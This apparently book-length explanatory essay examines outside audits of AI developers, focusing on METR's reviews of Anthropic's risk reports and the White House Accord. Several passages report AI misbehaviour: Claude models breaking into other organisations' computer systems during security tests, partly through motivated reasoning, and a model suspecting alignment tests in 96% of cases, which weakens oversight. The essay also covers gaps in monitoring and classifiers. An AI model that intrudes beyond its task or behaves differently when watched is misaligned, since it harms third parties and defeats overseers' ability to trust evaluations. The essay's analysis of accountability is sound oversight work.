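Publishing this much is expensive, so the full procedure makes sense only for very large companies or very dangerous products. Every year, a platform has to pay for an assessment, an outside audit, a reply and several redacted documents. In an invented example, a platform with 45 million users that spent €5 million on these would pay about 11 cents per user, while a firm that sold 10,000 talking toys a year would pay €10 per toy for a €100,000 audit alone. If the toy firm had only six employees, it would probably also have to take people off product testing to write the reports.

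A simpler version would keep the reply and drop most of the paperwork. New York could require employers to publish each new bias audit next to the previous one, with a paragraph on what they had changed in between. An employer with a ratio of 0.4 two years running would then have to say publicly what, if anything, it had changed. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws also require a central archive and a standard format, which would save researchers hundreds of hours and make old results harder to remove from public view. The city would still need to find the employers that have decided the law doesn't apply to them.

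## What do outside reviews of the leading AI developers show?

The largest AI developers publish hundreds of pages about the risks of their models. Most of this concerns catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, rather than harms such as a child's misplaced attachment to a toy. But readers who want to know whether a developer's assessment is right, and whether it fixed the problems it found, face much the same difficulty as a parent assessing an AI toy. Outside reviewers have begun to check some of these documents. The fullest public example concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

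### What the developers publish

Before releasing a model, a large developer typically tests what the model can do, including dangerous things, and how it behaves when given the chance to cause harm. The company compares the results with its own rules, adds safeguards and decides whether to release the model. It may publish three kinds of document about this work.

| Document | What it contains | What an outsider can do with it |
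|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company's rules on which dangerous abilities call for which safeguards | Compare the company's conduct with its rules |
| System card | Test results for a particular model | Repeat some of the tests on the released model |
| Risk report | An argument, with evidence, about how much risk remains | Look for weak steps in the argument |

A company can change its own rules, so readers need to know which version applied. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Nathan Calvin complained that the latest version of Anthropic's framework had dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was under control. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,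 defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

In October 2025, Anthropic tried out a risk report, a document that resembles an assurance case. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. METR's reviewers could read the unredacted report and interview Anthropic staff for their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

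### The claim that METR reviewed

The August 2026 report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July. It has a section on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic's argument has eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities for doing harm covertly. Several are about how the models behave, including that severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely". Others are about safeguards, which Anthropic thinks would probably stop a misbehaving model. Anthropic was least confident about its safeguards in the worst case, judging it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have this hidden, pervasive misalignment.

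Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or blacked out any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

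METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But METR believed this mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of their training or the safeguards around them. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

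An invented example shows why the reason matters. Suppose a company and a reviewer each estimate a model's risk by multiplying the chance that it is misaligned, the chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, and the chance that the safeguards would then fail.

| Estimate | Misaligned | Capable of catastrophe | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, current model | 5% | 2% | 30% | 0.03% |
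| Reviewer, current model | 30% | 2% | 50% | 0.3% |
| Company, stronger model | 5% | 50% | 30% | 0.75% |
| Reviewer, stronger model | 30% | 50% | 50% | 7.5% |

A company and its outside reviewer might both call a model's current risk low, even if the reviewer thinks it is ten times as high as the company does. When the next model is much more capable, the same disagreement could determine whether the company releases it. Similarly, an engineer who calls a robot's arm safe only because its motor is weak has to reassess it when the company fits a stronger one.

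That point may come soon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

### What the public couldn't see

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. METR was able to disclose that these examples made it think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without that disclosure, even a careful reader of all 186 public pages would have formed too favourable a view of an important safeguard, with no way to tell.

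METR had much more access for its next reviews, published in November. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

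This is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help its competitors do the same. But the redactions also meant that the public did not get better evidence, even though the reviewer had better access. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty.

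### Mistakes that came to light later

Preparing for an outside review can expose mistakes before the reviewer has read anything. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff later found transcripts the search had missed, including a fourth incident from January, while gathering material to share with the reviewer, METR.

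Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the original search provided, though Anthropic relied on its own model to look for misconduct by its models.

According to ai.rud.is, the August risk report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and the gap led it to raise its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The company deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but anyone who had relied on its earlier account of its safeguards would have thought this protection was complete.

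### When a model suspects a test

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a UK AI Security Institute study based on 25 expert interviews, describes three occasions for oversight: audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident. Audits become less informative if a model can recognise a test. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports a test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

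Suppose a flawed model does something seriously wrong in 5% of the test cases it takes for real, but never in those it suspects are tests. If it suspected nothing, its chance of getting through 100 cases without a failure would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a clean result would be strong evidence that the model was sound. If it suspects a test in 96% of cases, it does something wrong in only 4% × 5% = 0.2% of all cases, and its chance of a clean result rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. The testers would then need about 2,500 clean cases for evidence as strong as 100 would give if the model suspected nothing.

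The figure of 96% doesn't show that the model behaved differently because of its suspicions. A good nursery worker knows when an inspector is in the room but would be just as kind if the inspector left. A model that suspected a test even in ordinary use might behave well there too. Testers could look separately at the cases in which the model expressed no suspicion, but there would be only about four in every 100.

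A model that believes it is being tested could also behave worse. In the four break-ins, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. A model that believes its targets are imaginary has less reason to hold back, so a bad result in a test can be misleading too. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as to the set-up.

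### Did Anthropic act on earlier reviews?

METR had already raised the problem of test awareness in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly because the model's awareness of tests might weaken the evidence that it was well aligned. The August report lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". The company has acknowledged the weakness, though it may have done so without METR's prompting. Readers can now treat the results with more care, but the acknowledgement doesn't make the tests harder for the model to recognise.

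In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Its evidence included an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In May, METR recommended a larger sample, finer answer options, different framing, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

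Anthropic responded to METR's review by planning changes to the report, and METR reviewed those too. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which was METR's main objection. METR expected the public report to include the planned changes and promised another review if any differences affected its opinion. Rewriting the report couldn't make the original survey larger, so only a later survey could show whether Anthropic had followed the advice to run a larger one.

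METR's three reviews of the risk reports have a similar pattern.

| Subject and date | What METR worked from | METR's view of the risk | What METR disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, May 2026 | The February report and some non-public material | Very low, as Anthropic said | Whether the report's evidence showed this |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal August report alone | Low, as Anthropic said | Whether Anthropic could rule out misalignment |
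| Automated research, November 2026 | A private version of the August report and extensive other data | Low, as Anthropic said | Whether the models were still below an early warning threshold |

METR agreed with Anthropic's rating each time, but did not necessarily endorse the argument for it. In May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

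What followed the November disagreement is clearer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. But it gave a different reason, relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing doesn't show whether METR's review influenced the decision. A list of METR's findings with Anthropic's response to each, like the replies that the EU requires from large platforms, would make this much easier to tell.

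### How independent is METR?

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that from October six METR staff received nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They also got company computers and office space, and Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. The October misalignment review began before this arrangement and was done without that access.

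In his reply to Calvin, Amodei also defended Anthropic's wider record. He argued that the company had made many commercially costly decisions for the sake of safety, such as adopting strong safeguards against biological weapons, but accepted that it had also made mistakes.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR says that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can take back whatever authority it has given them, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

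The October review severely criticised Anthropic's evidence, which somewhat weakens the suspicion that METR tells the company what it wants to hear. Anthropic also allowed the review to be published when it could have blocked it. But while a company can veto publication, the public sees only the reviews it didn't block. The arrangement from October removes that problem for METR's risk analysis, although Anthropic can still redact the evidence.

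According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust that helps govern Anthropic could also have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so. The request would then have come from someone other than the managers whose work was under review.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a voluntary pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

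### The White House Accord

Outside reviews are about to become more common in the United States. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
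- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The Accord goes further than New York's hiring law because companies are expected to fix the problems they find. However, the company's own team and board are responsible for checking the fixes. The external auditor assesses whether the controls work, and could do that without checking what happened to each of last year's findings.

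In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on deadlines for safety measures, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Each is also to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then.

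| Question | What the companies and the White House have settled |
|---|---|
| When must a company hire an auditor? | By 31 December 2026 |
| When must the auditor finish? | No date |
| What standard does the auditor apply? | None in the Accord, though companies must set their own minimum standards for controls by 31 January |
| Who counts as qualified and independent? | No definition |
| Who sees the results? | The board committee, with no stated duty to publish |
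| What happens to a company that breaks its promise? | No legal penalty, because the Accord is voluntary |

A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything. It would also be hiring the auditor a month before its own standards for the controls are due. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The Accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

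In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, Desai (2026) calls the missing definitions a critical gap. Two developers could keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was judging, which the EU's rules for toy examiners would not allow. Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so her firm would probably gain from the minimum qualifications and accreditation she recommends. Her description of the gap is still easy to check, because the Accord is only two pages long.

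She also describes a joint offering from an American accountants' body and the company AIUC. It combines a standard examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This would suit products that change often.

### Who would do the audits?

Few people have all the skills needed to audit a leading AI developer. Someone who understands how a model behaves may never have examined a company's records, and an experienced accountant may not know how to tell whether a model has recognised that it is being tested.

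The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) set out plans to build a profession for this work. A group of professional bodies and other organisations would develop a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and work out what information assessors need from developers. Certification for individual assessors could follow. The code could include a rule against accepting contracts that let the client veto a bad report, and certified assessors who broke it would risk their standing, but the code couldn't make developers open their records.

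CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys American plans from state and federal legislators, the executive branch and industry. Some would require audits of particular uses of AI. Others would license private organisations to certify models, or have a government body approve systems before release. CDT agrees that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and notice risks that the developer missed. But it cautions that it is "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people don't agree on which risks matter most.

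In its companion analysis, CDT warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a developer might answer a complaint by citing a favourable audit that did not cover the harm in question. CDT also worries that assessors will neglect the harms that affect people most. The risks named in the White House Accord are hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into systems they shouldn't. An auditor could examine all of these thoroughly without testing how the model, once built into a toy bear, responds to a three-year-old who says she is sad.
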